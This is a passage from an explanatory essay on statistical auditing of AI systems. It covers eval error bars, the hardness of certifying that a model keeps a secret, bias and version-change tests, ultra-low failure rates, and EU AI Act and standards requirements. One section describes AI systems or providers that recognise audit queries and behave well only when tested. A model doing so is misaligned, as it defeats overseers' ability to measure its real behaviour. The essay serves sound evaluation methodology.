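Miller (2024) derives this formula for language-model tests in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Adding inputs shrinks both terms, while adding runs per input shrinks only the second.

For system A, which passes 95% of the time on every input, the first term is zero. For system B, which always passes on 95% of inputs and never on the rest, the second term is zero. If both systems face many thousands of inputs, a budget of 1,000 runs gives these standard errors:

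| How the auditor divides 1,000 runs | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 inputs, one run each | 0.7 points | 0.7 points |
| 100 inputs, ten runs each | 0.7 points | 2.2 points |
| 10 inputs, 100 runs each | 0.7 points | 6.9 points |

New inputs are never worse than repeats for estimating an average, as long as they are no harder to obtain. Miller works out the case where questions' pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With the same number of questions, two runs per question cut the variance of the estimate by a third compared with one run, and four cut it by half. More runs can never cut it by more than two thirds.

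Real tests can be closer to system B. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model's five runs either all passed or all failed on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. The researchers used a fairly low temperature of 0.3 and warn that the figures may not hold at higher temperatures. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where differences between questions account for about 80% of the variance.

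New problems aren't free, however, because someone has to write and check them. If a new input costs c_input and a run costs c_run, the best number of runs per input is

k = √( E[p(1 − p)]/Var(p(x)) × c_input/c_run )

In Zhou and colleagues' data, the first ratio is about 0.28, so five runs per problem are optimal if a new problem costs about 88 times as much as a run. Zhou and colleagues think measuring the two variances is a better reason to repeat runs, and two or three runs per problem are enough for that.

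Treating repeated runs of a problem as if each were a new problem gives the wrong margin of error. Zhou and colleagues pooled each model's 495 runs this way, and the resulting intervals were about half as wide as they should be for a claim about new problems. For a claim about only the 99 problems tested, the first term of the formula disappears, and the pooled intervals were about twice as wide as necessary. With correct intervals for new problems, the researchers couldn't separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighboring models in their ranking.

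Testers can also divide their runs unequally. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) gives more runs to tasks whose results vary more, which cut the variance of the score by an average of 13% to 34% compared with equal repeats. The ideal number of runs is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the task's pass rate, so a task with a pass rate of 50% gets about five times as many as one with a pass rate of 99%. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between repeated runs to justify narrower intervals. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, its intervals were a median of 30.6% narrower than those from random sampling on the same budget.

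An audit method that shifts most of its runs away from requests that pass the first few is good for estimating a benchmark score but is likely to miss rare failures. A request that the assistant mishandles once in 100 runs will probably pass those first few runs and then get little further testing.

### Finding a leak and proving that there is none

Neither method can show that an assistant never leaks a secret. Feng and Stiller studied how hard this is to prove even when the auditor has a complete description of the model. They assume a fixed set of permitted prompts and a program that recognizes a leak.

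Feng and Stiller prove that deciding whether any leak exists is *NP-complete*. A problem is in *NP* if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, even if finding one is slow, as with a large sudoku. Here, an auditor who is given a prompt and the random draws that supposedly produced a leak can check by rerunning the model. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for any one of them would lead to fast methods for all the others. No one has found such a method, and most experts doubt that one exists.

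Certifying that a deterministic model has no leak is *co-NP-complete*. One prompt that leaks is enough to refute the claim, but there is probably no general way to write a short proof that no such prompt exists. An auditor who sees only the model's answers has to try every prompt before declaring it safe.

The stochastic case is harder still. Suppose the claim is that every prompt leaks with a probability of at most 1%. To refute it, the auditor has to show that more than 1% of all possible random draws for some prompt produce a leak, so a single leak is not enough. Deciding whether a given prompt exceeds the limit is as hard as any problem in the class *PP*, which covers problems of deciding whether more than half of all possible draws give a certain result. To certify the system, the auditor has to settle this for every permitted prompt, which puts certification in the class *co-NP^PP*,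 where a search over all prompts is combined with counting draws.

Repeated runs can replace the exact count if the leak rate isn't close to the limit. If a prompt leaks either at least 2% of the time or at most 0.5% of the time, a thousand runs will almost certainly show which, but they can't distinguish 1% from 1.0001%. The auditor still has to find the worst prompt.

These results describe the hardest cases, so a particular system may be much easier to certify. Feng and Stiller identify a simplified type of language model for which certification is fast, and show that a modest extension of it makes certification hard again. An operator can also make the proof easy by adding a reliable filter that replaces every leak it recognizes with a harmless message. Then no prompt can produce a leak of the kind the filter recognizes, whatever the model writes. The payment system that blocks late refunds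 works the same way.

To see how much ordinary audits miss, Feng and Stiller planted fictitious 16-character secrets in two language models and trained the models to refuse requests for them. For each secret, they tried all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set, with deterministic outputs. In 30 of the 48 combinations of secret and model version, at least one prompt leaked the secret.

An auditor who tried only 256 randomly chosen prompts would, on average, miss every leak in 41% of these 30 leaking combinations. Most of the misses would come from 13 combinations in which seven or fewer prompts leaked. If only one prompt leaks, the auditor has to try 3,892 of the 4,096 to have a 95% chance of finding it. If 256 random prompts produce no leak, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that the set contains at most 46 leaking prompts.

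Choosing prompts that resembled earlier successes typically found about 28% of the leaking prompts, compared with the 6% expected from random choice. But it missed about as many secrets entirely as random choice did, because it had no successes to match until it found a first leak. Such a search is useful for refuting a claim of secrecy, but if it finds nothing, the auditor can't apply the 3/n bound, because the prompts weren't drawn at random.

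Even the complete check applied only to the conditions of the test. When Feng and Stiller processed the same prompts in batches of eight instead of one at a time, the verdict changed for 342 combinations of prompt and secret, and one secret that had seemed safe now leaked.

### Testing equal treatment

One run can't refute a claim of equal treatment. Jamroga and colleagues describe voting software that breaks ties at random. If the software always chose the same candidate, every result would still be legitimate, and no one could detect the problem from a single election. They suggest breaking ties outside the software, for example with a public coin toss. Someone auditing a language model for political bias can't do this and has to compare many runs.

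The number of runs an auditor needs depends on the smallest difference that matters. If a model refuses 5% of requests from one side and 15% from the other, about 140 requests per side give the auditor an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 10% and 12%, the auditor needs about 3,800 per side for the same chance.

No finite test can show that two refusal rates are exactly equal. If the model refuses 10% of 3,800 requests from each side, the true rates could still differ by up to about 1.3 percentage points. The auditor can claim that any difference is probably smaller than that, but has to decide whether a difference of that size would matter.

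Refusals are easy to count, but a difference may instead lie in what the answers mean. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe a test for this. An auditor could use it to find out whether a small change in a patient's history alters a model's medical advice:

1. The auditor collects a number of answers to the original prompt and the same number to the changed one.
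2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculates how similar the answers are to each other.
3. The auditor measures how much the similarities *within* the original group differ from those *between* the two groups.
4. The software shuffles all the answers into two random groups many times and repeats the measurement.

If the change makes no difference, the real groups should differ about as much as groups made by shuffling the answers at random. If few shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the real one, that is evidence of a real effect. The shuffles reuse the same answers, so the comparison needs no further calls to the model.

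Rauba and colleagues warn that a negative result means only that the test found no difference in meaning. In a poster, they report that with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected between 2% and 23% of the changes that should have affected the output, depending on the model. An auditor who relied on this test alone would miss most of these changes.

### Detecting changes between versions

The same methods can compare two versions of a system, which is useful because providers may change a model without changing its name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) proposes a cheap check that sends the model a single arbitrary token and compares the probabilities of the next token over time, allowing for the small variations that occur even when the model hasn't changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) explains that because such a check has to run repeatedly, its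 designers must balance false alarms, missed changes and cost. A positive result shows that something changed, but not whether the system now behaves worse.

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for changes in a chosen behavior, such as how toxic the replies are. The test works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and sends each prompt to both the old and new versions of the model. A program scores the two replies, and the auditor bets on how the scores will differ. A small neural network learns from earlier prompts which differences to bet on.

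If the behavior hasn't changed, the bets are fair, so the auditor's money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. An auditor who raises the alarm at $20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, no matter how often they check the balance or when they stop. This means they can extend a test after seeing the first results. They can also set a tolerance so that small changes don't trigger an alarm.

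Richter and colleagues used further training to remove the safety training from three models, producing ten altered versions of each. The test detected the altered versions of Llama 3 closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. When nothing had changed, it reported a change less than 5% of the time. But a test that scores toxicity can't detect that the refund assistant has started to pay refunds for late returns.

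### Failure rates too low to measure

Some systems need failure rates far below anything these audits can confirm. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing can't establish the reliability of software that lives depend on. The aviation target, for example, is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, confirming it would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

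Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a similar argument in the same year. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites it to support the point that such claims require a very large number of trials. A clean record gives little assurance about a much longer future. Suppose someone has no idea what the failure rate is and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n clean runs, the chance that even the next n are all clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half when n is large.

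AI systems are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because developers can run thousands of copies at once. At one cent per run, three billion runs would cost $30 million, which a large company could afford. But the test inputs would also have to match real use extremely closely. If one real request in a million is of a kind the test omits, failures on those requests alone could raise the overall failure rate to a thousand times the target.

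Grader errors would be another obstacle. If the grader wrongly flagged one run in 10,000, people would have to review 300,000 false alarms. If it missed half of the real failures, the true bound would be twice as high.

Engineers often reach very low failure rates by adding a second safeguard. Suppose a wrong refund goes out only if both the assistant and a separate payment check fail, and each passes 1,500 tests without a failure. Each has a failure rate below 0.2%. If their failures are independent, both fail together less than about four times in a million. But Butler and Finelli objected that no one can confirm independence at very low failure rates. In this example, a misleading order record could make both safeguards fail at once.

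*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* describes a bound from 2020 that doesn't assume the safeguards fail independently. Each safeguard must fail at least as often as both fail together, so the 3,000 clean tests can be pooled. This bounds the rate of joint failure at 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which is half the bound for a single safeguard but about 250 times the figure that assumes independence.

### Systems that behave differently when tested

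All of these bounds assume that the system behaves the same way in an audit as in ordinary use. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers providers who promise one model and secretly serve another, such as a compressed version of it. If the auditor's queries look unusual, a dishonest provider can recognize them and send only those to the promised model.

Suppose a system recognizes 90% of an auditor's requests as tests and behaves perfectly on them. Only about 30 of 299 clean runs are then evidence about its ordinary behavior, so they support a failure rate "below 10%" instead of "below 1%". If it recognizes every request, the audit provides no evidence about ordinary use, however many runs it includes.

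The model itself might also detect a test, for example from invented names or an unrealistic order record. The test inputs then differ from real ones, so the audit estimates an average over the wrong input distribution. If the auditor sends an exact copy of a real request through an ordinary customer account, the model and the provider have few clues that it is a test. Making a test this realistic is harder with agents, because an auditor can't let a test agent pay real refunds and has to simulate the payment system.

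Choosing the inputs unpredictably also helps. Jamroga and colleagues assume that someone who tampers with an election knows the audit procedure but not which ballots the officials will draw. A developer who knows the exact test questions can train the system on them, but one who knows only how the auditor will draw them has to improve the system more broadly.

### Reporting only the best results

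A developer can also make a correct test misleading by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a system fails 1% of the time and the developer runs the 299-run audit ten times. There is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten audits is clean. If the developer publishes only a clean one, readers will think that a system with this failure rate had just a 5% chance of passing.

Reporting the best of several tests also inflates average scores. A system that passes every input 95% of the time scores about 95% on a typical test of 100 inputs, but the best of ten such tests scores about 98% on average. A developer who changed the prompt or the temperature for each test might sincerely believe that the highest-scoring setting is better. A new test of that setting alone would show whether it is.

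Readers can't correct for this unless they know how many tests the developer ran. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reviewed developers' safety reports and found that even a published zero can be hard to interpret. OpenAI based one result on repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google, in its Gemini report, counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts. The review covers one selected result per developer, so it doesn't show how common such differences are.

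Suppose a model solves none of ten hacking tasks in 30 attempts each. Because the tester drew only ten tasks, the model might still be able to solve up to 26% of similar tasks within 30 attempts, at 95% confidence. If each of the 300 failed attempts had been on a separately drawn task, they would support a success rate below 1%.

A developer can prevent most of these problems by fixing the inputs, settings, number of runs and pass criterion before the test, and publishing every result. An outside auditor can further limit selection by drawing the inputs after the developer has submitted the system, provided the developer can't withdraw a bad result and try again.

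## What laws, standards and audit reports ask for

For now, most developers can choose whether to set a threshold before a test. The European Union's AI Act will require providers of *high-risk* systems, such as tools for recruitment and credit scoring, to test them against thresholds set in advance. A provider is a company that puts such a system on the market. Providers will also have to ensure that their systems perform "consistently", a word the Act doesn't define. The refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk, so a hiring tool is a better example.

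### What "consistently" means in the AI Act

The EU AI Act uses the word "consistently" in its rules on testing and accuracy. The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the testing rules as amended in July 2026. Testing must ensure that high-risk systems "perform consistently for their intended purpose", and providers must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit this purpose. The accuracy rules, in the Commission's *Article 15*, require these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle".

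The universal reading, on which every run must pass, does not fit this wording well, because a probabilistic threshold would be pointless if a single failure broke the law. Article 9 also lets providers put a system on the market with some remaining risk if they judge that risk acceptable, and Article 15 requires systems to be only "as resilient as possible" to errors.

Providers will probably find it easiest to defend the interpretation that consistency means holding on average. Accuracy is normally an average, and "in those respects" refers back to the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. On this reading, a hiring tool that assesses 95% of applicants correctly in its first year and 95% in its second has performed consistently, even if it made its mistakes about different kinds of applicant in the second year or sometimes gave the same résumé different verdicts.

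An average fits Article 9 less well. Suppose a provider sells the tool for both office and warehouse jobs, and 95% of applications are for office jobs. If the tool is right about every office applicant and wrong about every warehouse applicant, its average accuracy is 95%, but it hardly performs consistently for its intended purpose. The rest of the article also supports this reading. Providers must judge both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall risk acceptable, so an acceptable overall risk can't make up for an unacceptable risk from one hazard. They must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

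Article 15 also requires resilience against inputs designed to make the system fail. An average over ordinary applications is weak evidence of this resilience, because an attacker chooses the input.

Neither article mentions repeated runs on the same input. An applicant whose résumé passes on Monday and fails on Tuesday could argue that the tool is "inconsistent" in the ordinary sense, and that Article 15 lists "inconsistencies" within the system among the things the system must withstand. The provider could reply that the tool met its threshold and has to withstand inconsistencies only as far as possible.

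The wording seems to fit best with a threshold that the system meets in each important part of its intended use and keeps meeting after updates. This is stricter than a threshold for the average over all applicants but weaker than a threshold for every input, which no provider could test. Other readings are defensible, and courts have had little opportunity to choose between them because the duties don't apply yet.

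Providers must also declare the system's accuracy, and the metric they used, in the instructions for use. Article 15 itself doesn't require them to add the number of runs or a confidence level. A declared accuracy of 96% could come from 48 correct results out of 50, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 86% to 99.5%. It could also come from 48,000 out of 50,000, which narrows the range to about 95.8% to 96.2%.

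### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU postponed them with an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as toys and medical devices.

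The preamble to the Omnibus, on EUR-Lex, cites late standards and the late creation of national authorities as reasons for the delay. The Commission had wanted the dates to depend on when standards became available. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, notes that the final law dropped this condition, so the duties will apply on fixed dates even if the standards aren't ready.

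According to the preamble, a provider that lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties. The exemption ends when the provider makes a significant change to the design.

This rule suits a machine that is fixed when it leaves the factory better than it suits a hiring tool that calls another company's language model over the internet. If that company replaces the model under the same name, the tool may start to treat applicants differently even though the tool's provider has changed nothing. The exemption depends on the system's design, and it isn't obvious whether replacing the model counts as a change to that design.

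### What the European standards add

The Act leaves the details to *harmonised standards*, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission will check each standard against the Act and, if satisfied, list it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider who follows a listed standard is then presumed to meet the requirements it covers. If such a standard set a minimum pass rate, that rate could therefore become what "appropriate" means in practice.

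CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. It treats risk as having two components, the probability of harm and its severity, which are also used to calculate expected harm. Its definition of a test report includes a note that the report "may contain statistical analysis". CEN-CENELEC circulated the draft for comment in May 2026 and may still change it.

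The standards on accuracy and robustness are further behind. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page from DIN, the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of its project on the accuracy part, two days after the duties were originally due to apply. DIN gives the same date for the robustness part. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes the accuracy standard as not specific to any sector. It is therefore unlikely to set a single minimum figure, because an error rate that is tolerable for a tool that sorts résumés could be far too high for a medical device.

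It makes sense to let the threshold depend on the use, but this lets the provider choose both the threshold and the test. For most Annex III systems, no outside assessor has to approve the choice in advance. According to the Omnibus preamble on EUR-Lex, outside assessment bodies currently handle only biometric systems within Annex III. Similarly, New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish impact ratios but sets no minimum.

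### A robustness test with a threshold but no confidence level

A draft ISO/IEC standard on the robustness of neural networks (2025) goes further in describing how to use a threshold. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", but its tests are statistical. In one test, testers expose the system to a disturbance, such as typing errors in the text, and count how often it fails. They must set a threshold beforehand and justify it. The system counts as robust if its *measured* failure rate is below the threshold.

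The measured failure rate may be well below the true one. A system that fails 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of passing ten tests in a row, and its measured failure rate of zero would then meet a 1% threshold. Ten tests would be poor practice because the draft requires representative test data, but its pass rule includes no minimum number of tests and no confidence level.

Another test in the draft compares performance under normal and difficult conditions, and the system passes if the drop is below a threshold. With a limit of three percentage points, a system that falls from 60% to 58% passes and one that falls from 95% to 90% fails, even though the second performs better in both conditions. Someone who reads that a system is "robust" in this sense therefore also needs to know its normal performance.

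The draft is more precise about inputs. Developers have to describe the *domain of use* (the inputs they designed the system for) and the disturbances likely to occur there. They must then check each part of the domain against its own threshold. This is close to the reading of Article 9 suggested above, since a hiring tool that failed every warehouse applicant couldn't pass because of its results for office jobs.

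In one of the draft's examples, the developers of a speech recognition system expected equal numbers of men and women to use it, but 80% of its users are men. The system's average, like the refund assistant's, can change with the mix of inputs, and the draft treats such a change as a robustness concern.

The draft also requires checks after release. If an operator moves the system to different hardware, the checks have to allow for changes in arithmetic, including the order of calculations, which is one reason language models' outputs vary at temperature zero. Operators must regularly collect data that represents current use and test the system against the original thresholds. A provider who did this could reasonably argue that its system performs consistently "throughout its lifecycle".

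*Stability*, one of the properties that testers can check in this way, means only that the output stays the same when the input changes in a specified way. A hiring tool that rejects a qualified applicant whether or not the résumé contains a typo is stable. Stability is easy to test because testers don't need to know the correct answers, but like repeatability, it doesn't show that the system's outputs are correct.

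### Reliability over a period of time

ISO/IEC's general vocabulary for AI defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", as quoted in ISO/IEC's *Outline for Reliability of AI systems* (2024). Because the definition includes the word "intended", a system that consistently repeats the same mistake does not count as reliable.

The definition doesn't specify how often the behavior has to occur. The outline therefore proposes a *reliability level*, which measures failure-free operation over a stated period under stated conditions. Its example is software that applied business rules in a banking product. After extensive testing, the developers calculated that the software had only a 10⁻⁸ chance of running for an hour without a failure. They then aimed for an 85% chance of running for 24 hours without a failure and found 45 more potential faults to repair.

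If failures occur at a constant rate, a chance of 10⁻⁸ per hour means one failure about every 11,400 years, and an 85% chance of a day without failures means one about every six days. These figures are easy to understand for software that runs continuously, but for an AI agent they depend on how many requests it handles. If the refund assistant handles 100 requests an hour, an 85% chance of a day without failures requires a failure rate of at most about one in 15,000 requests. At ten requests an hour, one in 1,500 is enough. If the shop's traffic doubled, the chance of a day without failures would fall even if the assistant handled each request as well as before.

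The outline also states that an assessment makes it possible to be "x% confident" that a system will work well. This conflates the system's chance of getting through the period without a failure with the audit's confidence level, and a claim has to keep the two separate.

In another example, a system relies on a commercial language model. The supplier updates the model, which gets better overall but stops producing output in the format the system needs. The outline treats this as a reliability failure of the system. An ISO/IEC technical specification on the same subject is still a working draft.

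### NIST and aviation

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary US guide from 2023, similarly defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. It leaves organizations to decide how much risk to accept.

In March 2026, five Princeton researchers, including Rabanser and Kapoor, submitted *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* to NIST. They argue that inconsistent behavior is a security problem even when no one attacks the system. If an agent enforces an access rule in only some of its runs, someone can get past the rule by asking again. They want NIST to standardize tests with repeated runs, and operators to set reliability thresholds that an agent must meet before it leaves the test environment.

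They estimate that agents working on their own in critical infrastructure will need success rates between 99.9% and 99.999%. They also recommend running each task several times, but their tests used five runs per task, which is too few to establish such a rate. By the 3/n rule, supporting a success rate above 99.999% would take about 300,000 runs without a failure.

Aviation does have a numerical limit of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which US guidance for large aircraft applies to each type of failure separately. Regulators derived it from an overall target of no more than about one catastrophic accident caused by aircraft systems per ten million flight hours. They assumed that about 100 different failures could cause such an accident and divided the allowance among them. This is a more precise version of Article 9's requirement that both the risk from each hazard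 and the overall risk be acceptable.

The guidance sets the aviation limit on the average probability per flight hour. Under a second rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, so an aircraft maker can't use a good average to justify a design in which one broken part brings down the plane. A comparable rule for an AI agent might be that no single model output can delete a database. An operator can enforce this by requiring a second approval outside the model.

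| Document | Failure rate | Inputs or conditions | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Provider chooses | Intended purpose | None |
| ISO/IEC robustness draft | Developer chooses in advance | Domain of use and likely disturbances | None in the pass rule |
| ISO/IEC reliability outline | None | Stated period and conditions | An unspecified "x%" |
| NIST framework | None | Given time and conditions | None |
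| US aviation guidance | About one per billion flight hours for each type of catastrophic failure | Flight hours | None, because makers rely mainly on analysis |

### When one wrong answer leads to a claim

Someone harmed by a wrong answer doesn't have to show that the system is unreliable on average. The Princeton researchers cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger because its website chatbot had misinformed him about bereavement fares. They take the case to establish that organizations are legally responsible for what their agents say. That reading is a little strong, because a small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts.

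The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. A record of thorough testing might have helped the airline argue that it had. Tests of overall accuracy can therefore be relevant to whether a company was careful, even though they can't show that a particular customer got the right answer.

### Political neutrality

A US executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The second principle requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into the models' outputs. The order did not specify how often a model must meet the principles, which prompts to test it on or how many times to run them.

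The word "intentionally" makes neutrality depend partly on the developer's intent. A model that picked up a political slant by accident from its training data might comply, while a model with a smaller but deliberate slant would not. An auditor who only compares outputs can measure the slant but can't tell whether it was deliberate. For that, the auditor would need evidence from inside the company, such as the instructions it gave to the people who rated the model's answers.

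Developers' own measurements of neutrality are averages. Anthropic's score of 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, for example, is based on 1,350 pairs. If the pairs pass or fail independently, the score's standard error is about 0.6 percentage points. If the model instead fails on whole topics, the test contains only 150 independent results, and the standard error for a claim about new topics is about 1.8 points. Two models that score 95% and 97% might then be equally even-handed.

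OpenAI estimated in 2025 that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias. That total includes replies about recipes, code and everything else people ask about. If one reply in 100 concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of political replies were biased. If one reply in 1,000 did, the same overall rate would mean that 10% of political replies were biased. The overall rate describes how often a typical user will come across bias, but someone asking about an election needs the rate for political questions.

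Neither result is a claim about each prompt. To claim that a model treats both sides equally on every topic, a developer would have to test each topic many times and publish the largest difference with its margin of error.

### Writing out an audit claim in full

Suppose an auditor's report on the refund assistant contains the sentence "The assistant consistently follows the refund policy." Like Article 9, this sentence doesn't define "consistently". A full version might read as follows.

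> Version 2.3 of the refund assistant, with the settings and model that customers used from 1 to 14 September 2026, mishandles late returns in fewer than 1% of runs on average. It mishandles a request if it pays a refund or doesn't pass the request to staff. The average is over English-language requests for late returns, in the mix that the shop received from June to August 2026. The auditor drew 473 of these requests at random and ran each one once with a simulated payment system, and the assistant mishandled one. The auditor had decided before the test to allow at most one failure and ran no other tests. A system that mishandles 1% or more of such requests on average would pass this test at most 5% of the time.

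The result depends heavily on which inputs the auditor chooses. Suppose, as before, that the assistant mishandles 10% of late returns, which make up one request in 100. If the auditor had drawn 473 requests from all those the assistant receives, only about five would have been late returns, and the assistant would have had a 92% chance of passing. In a test of 473 late returns, it would have almost no chance. An auditor could report a pass on either test as "The assistant consistently follows the refund policy."

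The full claim is about an average, so it can be true even if the assistant fails every time on a few requests, such as those that mention a lawyer. A shop worried about such requests has to ask the auditor to test them and report the result separately.

The claim also includes the unit the auditor counted, which varies between developers' safety reports. In this audit, every run used a newly drawn request, so there were 473 runs and 473 requests.

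Few customers would read the full claim, so the shop could publish a shorter sentence with a link to the rest: "In a test of 473 late returns in September 2026, the assistant mishandled one." This is hardly longer than the original sentence, and customers are unlikely to mistake it for a promise that the assistant will never fail.
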